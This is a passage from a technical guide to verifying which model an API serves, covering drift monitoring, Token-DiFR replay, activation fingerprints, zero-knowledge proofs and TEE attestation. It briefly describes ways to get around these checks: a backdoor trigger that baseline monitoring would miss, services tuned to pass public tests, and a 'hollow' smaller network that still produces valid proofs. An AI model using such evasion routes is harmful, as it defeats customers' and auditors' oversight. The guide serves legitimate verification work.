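Chauvin and colleagues used the method to monitor 189 endpoints at 10 providers every hour for more than four months. After each new response, they compared the latest 24 responses with the previous 24. Across all endpoints, this came to 42.8 years of monitoring and about 375,000 comparisons. At the usual 5% false alarm rate, they would have had about 19,000 false alarms to investigate.

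They therefore reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the probabilities of the returned tokens have typically risen or fallen by a factor of 2.7, so they counted only large shifts. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

| Provider | Changes per endpoint per year | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Combined years of monitoring |
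|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 71 | 13.0 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, although anyone who hosts such a model could keep serving the same files indefinitely. This is partly because the sample consisted mostly of open models. But OpenAI, xAI and Azure, which mainly sell closed models, accounted for about a quarter of the monitoring time. They had three of the changes, compared with the nine or ten expected if all the endpoints had changed equally often.

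Outsiders don't know what caused most of the shifts. On one Chutes endpoint, the token names changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer. When the researchers asked about some early alarms, Lambda and Nebius replied that they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Fireworks and xAI didn't answer. The 0.86 figure is therefore a rate of large, mostly unexplained shifts. Counting smaller changes would raise the total, and some of the 37 may have been hardware or software changes that didn't alter the weights.

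### Prompts balanced between two answers

Only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints that responded returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduced B3IT, a method that needs only text. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are nearly tied as the model's top choice.

When two tokens tie for the top score, the output at low temperatures is extremely sensitive to small changes in the model. If the scores of two tokens differ by Δ, the higher-scoring one is exp(Δ/T) times as likely as the other at temperature T. Suppose the scores are equal and a small update raises one of them by 0.01. At temperature 1, the split moves from 50–50 to 50.25–49.75, a change too small to notice. At temperature 0.001, the favoured token becomes exp(10), or about 22,000, times as likely and is chosen almost every time.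 On an ordinary prompt, where the top token might lead by 5, the same token is chosen before and after the update.

Exact ties between the top tokens would almost never occur if computers kept unlimited digits, but rounding makes them fairly common. At temperature 0, rounding errors then decide which token is chosen, as they occasionally did for Feynman's birthplace. To find border inputs, the tester sends very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The researchers found at least one border input on 78% of 131 endpoints, usually with fewer than 1,500 requests. One model's border inputs are hardly more likely than other prompts to work for a different model, so the tester has to search again for each model, and usually after each change.

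For each of five border inputs, B3IT collects 50 answers as a baseline and three new answers at every check. The simplest rule reports a change if a token appears in one set of answers but not in the other. Three answers are too few for this rule. If two tokens are equally likely and nothing has changed, the chance that all the new answers agree is

2 × (1/2)³ = 25% with three answers, and 2 × (1/2)⁸ = 0.8% with eight

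With five such prompts, at least one would raise a false alarm in 76% of checks that use three answers per prompt, and in 4% of checks that use eight. These figures also hold only if the answers are independent. If a server processes the requests in the same batch, similar rounding errors might push all the answers the same way, and false alarms would be more common.

In practice, the researchers used a less strict rule based on how far the token frequencies had moved, averaged over the prompts. On a larger set of TinyChange models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best competing text-only method scored 0.61 for about the same money.

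They then checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight changes that lasted at least four days, the minimum they counted. Together AI's changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026, Together redirected requests for Mistral 7B to a different model, Ministral 3 14B. Two other changes affected DeepSeek V3 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together had redirected that model to a newer version on 23 January, and the researchers suggest that the other two companies may have done the same, but Together's redirect is weak evidence of what they did.

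Eight changes in 23 days works out to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the 2025 study. The two studies covered different endpoints and used different rules, and eight events are too few for a precise estimate. At least one of the eight was also announced, so neither figure is strictly a rate of unannounced change.

Both methods are becoming harder to use on the newest closed models, such as GPT-6 Astra, which neither returns log probabilities nor lets customers set the temperature. Even where log probabilities remain available, a provider can make the test more expensive by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter.

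A monitor can also compare ordinary text at whatever temperature the endpoint allows, but it has to send more requests. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which sends 800 short requests per check. In controlled trials with hourly checks, it detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and 8-bit quantization at the first check after the change. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In November 2025, it reported a change in DeepInfra's version of Kimi K2 at nearly every check, but never in Moonshot's own.

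### Steady outputs and changing labels

Logprob tracking raised no alarms at OpenAI's 19 endpoints in 2025, which seems to conflict with the 2026 system_fingerprint study, where OpenAI's label for the backend kept changing even under dated model names. Both studies covered gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Logprob tracking found no change in it between June and December 2025, but in spring 2026 the endpoint returned 129 different labels in two months.

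These results are compatible. The studies cover different periods, so OpenAI may have started changing its backend more often between them. They also measure different things. New software or a different group of machines can change the label without noticeably affecting the log probabilities, and even a noticeable effect would usually have fallen short of the 12 standard deviations and the minimum of 1.0.

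The 2025 study's test checks for a lasting change from one state to another, so it can miss constant rotation among many states. If OpenAI spread requests over dozens of configurations all day, each set of 24 responses would contain a similar mixture, and the averages would hardly change.

Although the study saw no changes in OpenAI's endpoints, it also can't rule out a few large ones. If each endpoint had changed an average of 0.43 times per year, the study would still have had a 5% chance of seeing no changes in 6.9 years of monitoring.

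A slower or subtler change may have affected GPT-4.1. In September 2025, Facchini (*Auditing a Moving Target*, 2026) asked gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 to decide how much to invest in a startup, varying only the founder's name and university. A year later, Facchini sent the same 5,400 requests to the same dated model name. The pattern of nine measured biases had changed more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). For example, the advantage for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and a repeat five weeks later gave 0.38.

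This suggests but doesn't prove that OpenAI changed the model. In the strictest analysis, none of the nine differences was significant on its own. The 2025 run also didn't record which model name OpenAI returned. If the shift is real, the answers can't show whether it came from the weights or the software around them.

### Responding to an alarm

A monitor that tests repeatedly needs a stricter rule than a single test does. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) studied a common way of monitoring an AI judge, a model that grades other models' answers. The method, which repeats a test with a 5% false alarm rate whenever a new result arrives, raised an alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed.

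A safer method treats each check as a bet that the endpoint has changed. The tester starts with 1 unit. With three answers from two tied tokens, the tester could multiply the total by 2.5 whenever all three agree and by 0.5 whenever they don't. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is

0.25 × 2.5 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 1

so the bets don't pay off on average. The chance that the total *ever* reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the tester looks. Four unanimous checks in a row bring it from 1 to 39, which is enough for an alarm. A long quiet period shrinks the total and makes a later change slower to detect, so the tester may have to restart the bets from time to time, and the guarantee then applies to each restart separately. Both Li's method and Stability Monitor use more refined versions of this idea.

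After an alarm, the tester should first repeat the same check over several hours. If the difference disappears, the cause may have been a brief fault or a trial on some of the traffic. The tester should also confirm that their own software, settings and reseller haven't changed.

After detecting a change, the tester can repeat the test with different prompts, accounts and regions, ideally ones with a saved baseline. A shift on every prompt in one region suggests a regional rollout or different machines. A shift on one prompt in every region might come from a filter or an edited system prompt. If several providers host the model, comparing them can show whether the change is confined to one.

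Then the tester should read the provider's changelog and status page, and send the provider the request IDs and times from before and after the shift. Sometimes this identifies the cause. When Stability Monitor flagged the host Parasail in December 2025, Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, although the change was in the hardware and nobody had reported a new model.

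Whatever the provider answers, the tester still has to rerun the evaluations that someone relies on. For the insurer, these would be the questions about policies and the tests of what the chatbot refuses to answer. The tester cannot tell from a shift in the log probabilities after "x" whether the model now misreads flood exclusions.

Rerunning an evaluation can introduce error if an AI judge grades the answers, because the judge may have changed since the first run. Li proposes keeping a fixed set of answers that people have already graded and having the judge regrade some of them at regular intervals. The answers never change, so a shift in their grades must come from the judge. In all 60 trials, this method detected that a newer model had replaced the judge.

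An old score can also be a poor baseline when there has been no known change. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, gave a model the same kind of test on four dates, at high and low reasoning effort. The gap in accuracy between the two settings ranged from 7 to 26 percentage points. It's therefore better to learn how much the results of an important evaluation normally vary by running it several times before anything goes wrong, as Facchini did with the five-week repeat.

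After the investigation, the tester collects a new baseline but should keep the old one. A monitor that compares today's results only with yesterday's can miss a model that changes a little each week. Occasionally comparing new results with the first baseline would reveal the accumulated difference.

### Changes that monitoring misses

Monitoring can easily miss a change that affects few requests. In August 2025, a routing bug at Anthropic initially sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. A monitor making one request an hour would have reached those servers about once every five days, and a single odd response would barely change a daily average.

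Some changes affect only certain requests. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, point out that a reseller may choose a model according to the prompt, the customer's service tier, how busy its systems are, or how much the request looks like a test. A monitor that sends only the letter "x" would not notice if a provider made a classifier for biology questions stricter or sent the flagged questions to a weaker model, because "x" would never trigger the classifier. Tests of the first token can also miss changes that affect only later tokens, such as a setting that makes answers shorter.

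Rare triggers complicate monitoring. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code when it sees a certain phrase, as in the earlier example, may well shift the log probabilities after "x" and raise an alarm. The tester would then know that something had changed, but would have no reason to try that phrase. If the model already had the trigger when monitoring began, the trigger would be part of the baseline and raise no alarm.

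A provider may also change the service for some customers but not for the account that runs the monitor. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend spreading the checks across different accounts, locations and internet addresses and making them resemble normal traffic. They also suggest dividing the prompts into a public set, which lets other people repeat the check, and a private set that the tester replaces regularly. If answers to the private prompts change while those to the public ones stay the same, the provider may have tuned its service to pass the public test.

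## Checking outputs by recomputation and by mathematical proof

A verifier who has a model's weights can repeat the calculation behind an answer and check whether it produces the same words. This works on answers the provider has already given, so the insurer can again test a random sample of its policyholders' real conversations. If the weights are secret, the verifier needs a mathematical proof from the provider instead.

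### Exact replay

The strictest check is to run a saved prompt again with the same weights, settings and seed, and require exactly the same text. Even honest providers can fail this check with ordinary serving software, because batch size affects rounding. Batch-invariant software, which Thinking Machines released in 2025, removes this cause of failure.

Three operations in a language model add up long lists of numbers: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the step in which the model uses information from earlier tokens. Standard software varies how it splits these sums to keep the processor busy. The batch-invariant version of attention fixes the size of the pieces. It always splits a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is, so the rounding stays the same.

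Deterministic software can run more slowly because it leaves some of the processor idle. In Thinking Machines' test, Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with standard software and 42 seconds, about 62% longer, with the faster of two deterministic versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for the serving program SGLang, and recommends deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. More recently, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its own models, describes batch-invariant software with negligible overhead during generation.

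Other researchers avoid making every operation batch-invariant. *CoRun* (2026) found that batch invariance made three common operations take 2.12 to 5.61 times as long, and proposed processing requests in batches of a fixed shape instead. *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens the fast way, then checks them and redoes any that came out differently. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the overhead of LLM-42 grows with the share of traffic that needs repeatable answers. But if a customer asked for repeatability only on the requests they planned to audit, the provider could identify those requests and answer only them honestly.

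vLLM's batch-invariance feature at first required Nvidia's H or B series, but now runs on many Nvidia GPUs, AMD's Instinct range and some Intel chips. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still described it as beta in November 2026. The developers have tested it on more than 30 models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. A verifier should still test it on their own machines. *Batch-invariance*, a student project by Yang, In and Zhang (2025), tested the first version on small models, and none gave batch-invariant results.

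Exact replay also needs matching hardware and software versions. *Vosti* (2026) sets out conditions under which each request gives repeatable results, but it also assumes a fixed deployment. Cooper and colleagues have removed part of the hardware problem with their own multiplication routines, which gave identical bits on three types of Nvidia GPU where the standard routines had not. These routines cover a model's linear layers, but not every operation that leads to an answer. For image generators, *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) found no evaluated equivalent of batch-invariant software.

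### Token-DiFR: replay with a margin for rounding

Token-DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues proposed in November 2025, uses the seed while allowing for small rounding differences. It relies on how most serving software draws tokens: the software adds random noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which makes the chance of picking each token exactly equal to its probability under the model. The seed determines the noise, so a provider and a verifier with the same seed add the same noise and should nearly always pick the same token.

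The check has five steps:

1. The provider generates an answer using a seed that the verifier knows.
2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer into a reference copy, which computes the scores at every position in one pass. This is often three to five times as fast as generating the answer.
3. At each position, the verifier recreates the noise, multiplies it by the temperature and adds it to the scores. The token with the highest total is the expected one.
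4. The verifier subtracts the total of the provider's token from the total of the expected token. This difference is the margin.
5. The verifier averages the margins over many tokens, capping extreme values, and compares the result with the average from honest runs.

In symbols, the margin is

margin = (sₑ + T·gₑ) − (s꜀ + T·g꜀)

where s is a score, g is the noise, T is the temperature, and e and c mark the expected and claimed tokens. Suppose the temperature is 1, "Yes" has a score of 2.0 and noise of 0.1, and "No" has a score of 1.9 and noise of 0.3. The totals are 2.1 and 2.2, so the verifier expects "No". If the provider returned "Yes", the margin is 0.1, which a rounding difference could easily explain. If it returned "Perhaps", with a total of −1.8, the margin is 4.0. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, only about one token in 100,000 had a margin that large.

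In most honest runs, over 98% of the provider's tokens matched the expected ones. But most tokens are easy to predict, so 76% of Llama's tokens matched even with the wrong seed, and 92% matched with 4-bit weights. The size of the margins is more informative than the number of matches. The table shows how well the average margin identified two kinds of quantization in Qwen3-30B, the hardest of the three models that Karvonen and colleagues tested. The 8-bit cache holds intermediate results for earlier tokens, which providers can compress to save memory.

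| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights, AUC | 4-bit weights, AUC with at most 1% false alarms | 8-bit cache, AUC | 8-bit cache, AUC with at most 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.537 |
| 300 | 0.9993 | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.718 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.930 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens therefore applies to 4-bit weights and does not limit the rate of false alarms. A verifier who wants to make accusations should plan for about 1,000 tokens, which still takes little compute. Karvonen and colleagues report that the method also detects 8-bit weights within a few thousand tokens. Tests that compare only the text of the answers had almost no power to detect 8-bit weights.

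The seed also makes cheating harder. A provider running a 4-bit copy can lower the temperature slightly until the average surprisal of its answers matches the original's. With this adjustment, a test based on average surprisal performed near chance, but Token-DiFR still detected the copy because the individual tokens no longer followed from the seed.

An average can miss rare faults. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that made the software choose at random between the top two tokens 1% of the time. On Qwen3-30B, the average margin didn't reveal the bug when they accepted several hardware setups as honest, but counting only the very largest margins did, given 10,000 tokens. Anthropic's token-selection bug of August 2025 also appeared only some of the time, so a provider checking its own service should track both the average margin and the number of very large margins.

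### How differing hardware weakens the test

The verifier's threshold depends on how much honest runs differ. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, changing the GPU or the serving software made little difference, and about 99% of tokens matched in every honest setup. Qwen3-30B, a mixture-of-experts model, was much less stable. Its match rate fell to 97% when the provider used an older type of GPU than the verifier, and to 95% when it used Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM.

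The honest Hugging Face run had an average margin of 0.06, compared with 0.05 for the 4-bit copy (excluding tokens that the verifier's top-k and top-p settings ruled out). A verifier using this average alone could not have accepted the honest run without also accepting the 4-bit copy. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face run out of their main baseline, arguing that users must decide which differences between implementations they will tolerate. That is reasonable, but it means the good results for this model depend partly on which runs count as honest. When the provider and verifier used the same GPU type and software, the test could detect even a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 within a few thousand tokens. A customer should therefore ask which hardware and software version the provider uses.

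At temperature 0 there is no noise, so customers can run the test without a shared seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's resembled an 8-bit copy, as both companies had advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. A dishonest provider could pass the test by serving the genuine model only at temperature 0.

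A verifier can check ordinary traffic only if the provider accepts a seed with each request and discloses how it turns the seed into noise. A provider that already uses vLLM's standard method doesn't have to change its software. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject, needs a modified test. The provider would have to record how it arrived at each token, and Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested this case.

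### Activation fingerprints

A token does little to identify the model version when nearly every version would have chosen it. Activations, the intermediate results each layer passes on, are more informative because quantization shifts them slightly even when the chosen token stays the same. Each layer often produces 4,096 or more activations per token. Sending them all to the verifier would take far too much data, so the provider sends a short summary.

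TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues proposed in 2025, records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the last layer. Activation-DiFR, the other method by Karvonen and colleagues, combines the activations into a fingerprint using random multipliers that the provider and verifier both generate from a shared seed. For example, if the provider's activations are 3.0, 1.0 and 2.0, and the multipliers are 0.6, −0.8 and 0, the fingerprint is 1.8 − 0.8 + 0 = 1.0. If the verifier's copy of the model gives 3.1, 1.0 and 2.0, its fingerprint is 1.06, and the distance between the two fingerprints is 0.06. In practice, each fingerprint contains several such numbers.

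Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights in Qwen3-30B with an AUC above 0.999, and four were enough under the 1% limit on false alarms. On matching hardware, detecting the 8-bit cache at an AUC of 0.999 took an average of 0.28 bytes per output token, half as much as TOPLOC. With different GPUs, it took 7.25 bytes, compared with 32 for TOPLOC. The verifier doesn't need to know the sampling seed, but the provider must modify its software to save the fingerprints.

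These fingerprints show that the genuine model processed a text, but not that it generated it. A provider could have a cheaper model write "Yes, your policy covers flood damage", feed that sentence through the genuine model, and send the resulting activations, which would match the verifier's. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this removes the main incentive to cheat, since the provider still has to run the genuine model. Their figures suggest that the provider could still save some money, because one pass over a finished text is faster than generating it token by token. A dishonest provider might also care more about controlling the answer than about saving money. Combining the fingerprints with Token-DiFR would detect this substitution, because Token-DiFR checks the choice of each token.

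### Proving an answer without revealing the weights

Replay and fingerprints both require the verifier to have the weights, so customers of closed models can't use either method. Zero-knowledge proofs, introduced earlier for training, don't have this requirement. The provider first publishes a commitment, which ties the provider to particular weights without revealing them, as a published hash does.

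Next, the provider turns the calculation behind an answer into a long list of equations, such as a certain weight times a certain input equals a certain result. The answer is correct if every equation holds, but there may be billions of them, and many contain secret numbers. The verifier therefore checks them all at once. Each equation's error, meaning the difference between its two sides, is multiplied by a random number, and the results are added up. If all the errors are zero, the total is zero. If two equations have errors of 4 and −2 and their random multipliers are 7 and 9, the total is 28 − 18 = 10, which reveals the cheating. The provider must commit to its numbers before it learns the multipliers, so it has almost no chance of making the errors cancel. Further cryptography lets the verifier confirm the total without seeing the secret numbers.

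*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes what a proof establishes. The public knows the model's architecture A, the prompt x, the answer y and a commitment to the weights. The verifier accepts a proof only if some set of weights both matches the commitment and makes A produce y from x. The proof uses whole-number arithmetic with published rounding rules, so rounding causes no disagreement, and a public seed fixes any random choices. But the provider has to use the same arithmetic to serve its customers, or the proof may not reproduce the answer they received.

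Proofs are slow to produce. zkLLM, a system from 2024, could prove a calculation by a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, with a proof of about 200 kilobytes. Karvonen and colleagues report 803 seconds to prove one pass through the model, plus 986 seconds for the commitment. They cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer at that rate would take about 18 days, assuming a separate proof for every token. A proof of one pass over the finished answer might take much less time, but would still be far too slow for live chat.

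Newer systems are faster, although their figures are hard to compare. dcolley (2026), in *Verifiable AI Inference*, a survey posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, lists several:

- zkPyTorch, from March 2025, needs about 150 seconds per token for Llama 3 8B on a single processor core. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take about 21 hours.
- NANOZK, from 2026, proves each layer separately. Its 24 milliseconds is the time for *verification*, not for producing the proof, which it does 5.7 times as fast as an older toolkit called EZKL. When proving every layer costs too much, it can prove a selection.
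- A 2026 method from the company Ritual cuts proving from minutes to milliseconds. The provider commits to all the intermediate results but reveals only a few random ones, so one check can miss a fault that repeated checks would probably find.
- TensorCommitments, also from 2026, reportedly adds less than 1% to the provider's work for LLaMA 2. This is so far below zkLLM's cost that the two are unlikely to give the same guarantee.

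Some of the speed therefore comes from proving less. Customers can't buy a full proof, since Gong and colleagues knew of no company that sold real-time proofs of language model answers.

A provider can, however, answer immediately and produce proofs only for requests that an auditor later picks at random. Other systems skip the proof and recalculate only when there is a dispute. In Verde, which dcolley also describes, several providers run the same job with software that produces bit-for-bit identical results, and a referee settles any difference, much as in the training disputes described earlier.

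### What a valid proof leaves open

Even a perfect proof applies only to the committed weights, which the provider chooses. Gong and colleagues show that a provider can choose them so that a large declared network gives exactly the same answers as a much smaller one. The provider can then run the small network for its customers and still produce valid proofs for the large one. The cryptography works as intended, because the proof confirms the answer but not how much computation the provider used to get it.

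In their experiment, the provider ran a network with 6 layers but claimed to run one with 12 layers and twice the width. The proofs passed, and the answers were the same as the small network's. Serving took no longer than before, whereas a real network of the claimed size took 2.4 times as long to process a prompt and 3.1 times as long to generate text. Producing the proofs took 4.8 times as long, but a provider that faces only occasional audits might accept that.

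The conference reviewers doubted that providers would have much reason to do this. Customers usually judge a model by its answers, so they might notice a large exaggeration, and a small one might save little. The attack matters more when a price or a rule depends on the number of weights. It doesn't let the provider change models secretly, because if proofs from March and June refer to the same commitment, the same weights produced both answers.

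To learn which model the committed weights belong to, the verifier has to link the commitment to something outside the proof. For an open model, the published weights provide that link, and Gong and colleagues exclude this case from their attack. For a closed model, an auditor with access could check that the commitment matches the files they tested and publish the commitment with the test results. Later proofs would refer to the tested weights, whatever their size.

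Filters, routing and hidden instructions can still change what customers read. A proof about the network covers the prompt it received, including any text the provider added. If the provider keeps that text secret, the insurer can't tell from the proof which instructions shaped the answer.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Who needs the weights | What the provider must supply | Cost | What a pass shows |
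|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | Provider and verifier | Batch-invariant software, matching hardware and versions, seed | From almost nothing to about 60% more serving time, plus a rerun of each checked answer | The reference copy gives exactly this text |
| Token-DiFR | Provider and verifier | Seed and sampling method, or answers at temperature 0 | No extra work for the provider, one fast pass per checked answer | The tokens follow from the model, settings and seed, within a margin for rounding |
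| Activation fingerprints | Provider and verifier | Modified software and a few bytes per token or less | One fast pass per checked answer | The text is consistent with the model, whoever wrote it |
| Full zero-knowledge proof | Provider only | Commitment, proof and matching arithmetic | Minutes to hours or more of proving for large models, quick to verify | The committed weights give this answer |

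For an open model, Token-DiFR is usually the most practical choice. The insurer could send a fresh seed with every request, save the answers and replay a random sample. If 1% of answers came from another model, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The insurer should score each answer separately where the answers are long enough, because one bad answer in a hundred would barely change an overall average. Short answers are harder to judge, since a reply of 50 tokens may not contain enough evidence to distinguish the effects of a 4-bit copy from rounding differences.

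## Proving what is running with hardware attestation

Customers of a closed model can't rerun it to check its answers because they don't have the weights, and a full cryptographic proof takes far too long for live chat. With hardware attestation, the provider's machine produces a signed statement of the software it started with, and the customer checks the statement before sending a question. The provider keeps its weights secret and answers at almost normal speed, but the customer has to trust the company that made the chip.

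The attestation statement comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a machine that the hardware isolates from the rest. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design guide *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), even the machine's operating system can't read a TEE's memory, and debugging tools don't work inside it. Early TEEs protected a single program. Newer ones from AMD and Intel protect a whole virtual machine, a software version of a computer, so providers can run ordinary serving software inside with few changes.

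People mainly use TEEs to keep data secret from whoever operates the machine. Someone checking a model's identity cares more about the signed statement, but also needs the isolation, because an operator who could write to the memory could replace the model after the machine produced the statement.

### The steps of remote attestation

Suppose the insurer's provider runs an open model inside a TEE. Remote attestation lets the insurer's software check that machine over a network:

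1. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it, from the firmware to the operating system and the serving program. A protected register combines these hashes into a measurement.
2. When the insurer's software asks for a statement, the chip signs the measurement with a secret key. A certificate from the manufacturer shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
3. The request contains a new random number, and the signed statement has to contain the same number. This rules out a saved copy of an old statement.
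4. The insurer's software compares the measurement with the value published for the approved software.
5. The statement also contains a public key that the TEE generated for itself. The insurer's software encrypts the question with this key, so only the attested machine can read it.

The register in step 1 works as a chain:

new value = H( old value ∘ H(next component) )

where H is a hash function and ∘ joins values end to end. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value. A provider that loads an altered serving program therefore can't get back to the expected measurement by loading something else afterwards.

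*Remote Attestation*, from the AI company Cohere, describes these steps for the company's Model Vault Encrypted service. On AMD chips, a program on the customer's side checks the evidence. On Intel chips, an Intel service checks it and issues a token that expires after a few minutes.

Attestation can fail if even one step is left out. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that statements in WhatsApp's AI system originally contained no random number from the user. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could therefore have reused its statement indefinitely to pass off another server as the genuine one. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, fixed this before launch.

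### Why the GPU needs its own attestation

A large model does most of its arithmetic on GPUs, which are separate devices with their own memory. If the attestation covers only the main processor, the insurer knows that the right program started, but not what happened to the weights and the question after the program sent them to the GPUs.

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains that Nvidia's H100 GPU has a confidential mode with its own attestation keys. The processor and the GPU encrypt everything they send each other. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system in which the measured software checks the GPU and starts vLLM only if the GPU passes, so customers don't have to examine the GPU's evidence themselves.

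Zhou and colleagues report that the protection adds less than 7% overhead for most requests on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, and close to zero for larger models and longer texts.

A service with many GPUs also has to make sure that only the GPUs that passed the check handle its requests. Prem, a company that sells confidential inference, uses a router that keeps each session on the GPUs that the customer attested.

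Support for attestation on other chips is harder to establish. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a paper on cryptographic proofs, argues that attestation doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Google does mention protected TPUs in its design for Private AI Compute, according to Gloria Z, but *OpenPcc* (2026) finds Google's assurances difficult to verify. A provider that serves one model on several kinds of chip, as Anthropic does, might be able to attest only part of its service.

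### Tying the weights to the measurement

The start-up measurement usually leaves out the weights, because the machine loads them from disk later. An attestation can therefore show that the approved serving program is running even if that program has loaded the wrong model.

Tinfoil closed this gap in February 2026 with a tool called Modelwrap. It uses the disk check described earlier, in which Linux checks every block it reads against the root hash of a Merkle tree. Tinfoil passes the root hash to the operating system as a start-up option, which the hardware measures. The signed statement therefore covers both the expected hash and the code that enforces it. Tinfoil has to build a disk image once for each version of a model, in addition to the 0.8% extra storage and roughly 80% longer loading mentioned earlier. In its own tests, building the image took 4 minutes 5 seconds for a 183-gigabyte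 model and 13 minutes 25 seconds for the 554-gigabyte Kimi K2.

For an open model, the insurer can download the same Hugging Face commit, run Modelwrap and see whether it gets the same root hash. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* uses a simpler design. Its measured software contains the expected hashes of the weights, tokenizer and configuration, and a loader checks the downloaded files against those hashes before vLLM can open the model.

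Neither design alone detects a provider that rounds the weights to 4 bits while loading them, because the files on disk would still pass the check. The rounding would show up only in the serving program or its settings, so the attestation has to cover those too, and someone has to review them.

If the weights are private, users can verify only that they get the same model each time, not which model it is or whether it has the qualities its owner advertises.

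### Which services attest the model

Most services that use TEEs exist to keep prompts private, which a provider can do with any model. Zhou and colleagues cite Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which combines attestation with published software images. WhatsApp's system is likewise designed to keep messages private from Meta.

Microsoft's confidential inferencing service on Azure has a public policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

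Venice, which resells access to many models, offers attested inference as an option. Bednar (2026), in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, traced a request from an attested gateway through an attested router towards a GPU machine. The attested measurements did not cover the serving software or the weights. The gateway also built its code at each startup instead of running a fixed program, so its measurement didn't identify exactly what code ran there.

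| Service | What the attestation or its policy covers | Does it identify the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Tinfoil | Firmware, virtual machine and root hash of the weights | Yes, down to the exact files |
| Azure confidential inferencing | Approved versions of the model, serving software and system prompt | Yes, by approved version |
| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Firmware, operating system, serving software, container policy and GPU | Unclear, since Cohere's list doesn't name the weights |
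| Venice, August 2026 | Parts of the gateway, router and GPU machine | No |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Published software images | Its purpose is to protect user data |
| WhatsApp Private Processing | Software that handles messages | Its purpose is to protect user data |

Customers of the best-known closed models don't have this option. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern running AI systems, found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents confidential inference for its service. Google sells confidential virtual machines but doesn't offer confidential computing through Vertex AI's inference interface. *Beyond Training* argues that the technology is ready and that providers could comply if a regulator required it within two or three years.

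A reseller can't prove which model answered a request by attesting only its own machines. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) put a trusted execution environment (TEE) between customers and another company's model and sent 30 requests through it that named gpt-5.5 as the model. Checking the attestation took less than 5 milliseconds in 95% of cases. The resulting record shows which model name the gateway requested, but not which model ran, because the model ran on machines outside the TEE.

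### Tying a test result to the model

A TEE can also connect a safety test to the model that customers later use. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure for a provider and an auditor who don't trust each other:

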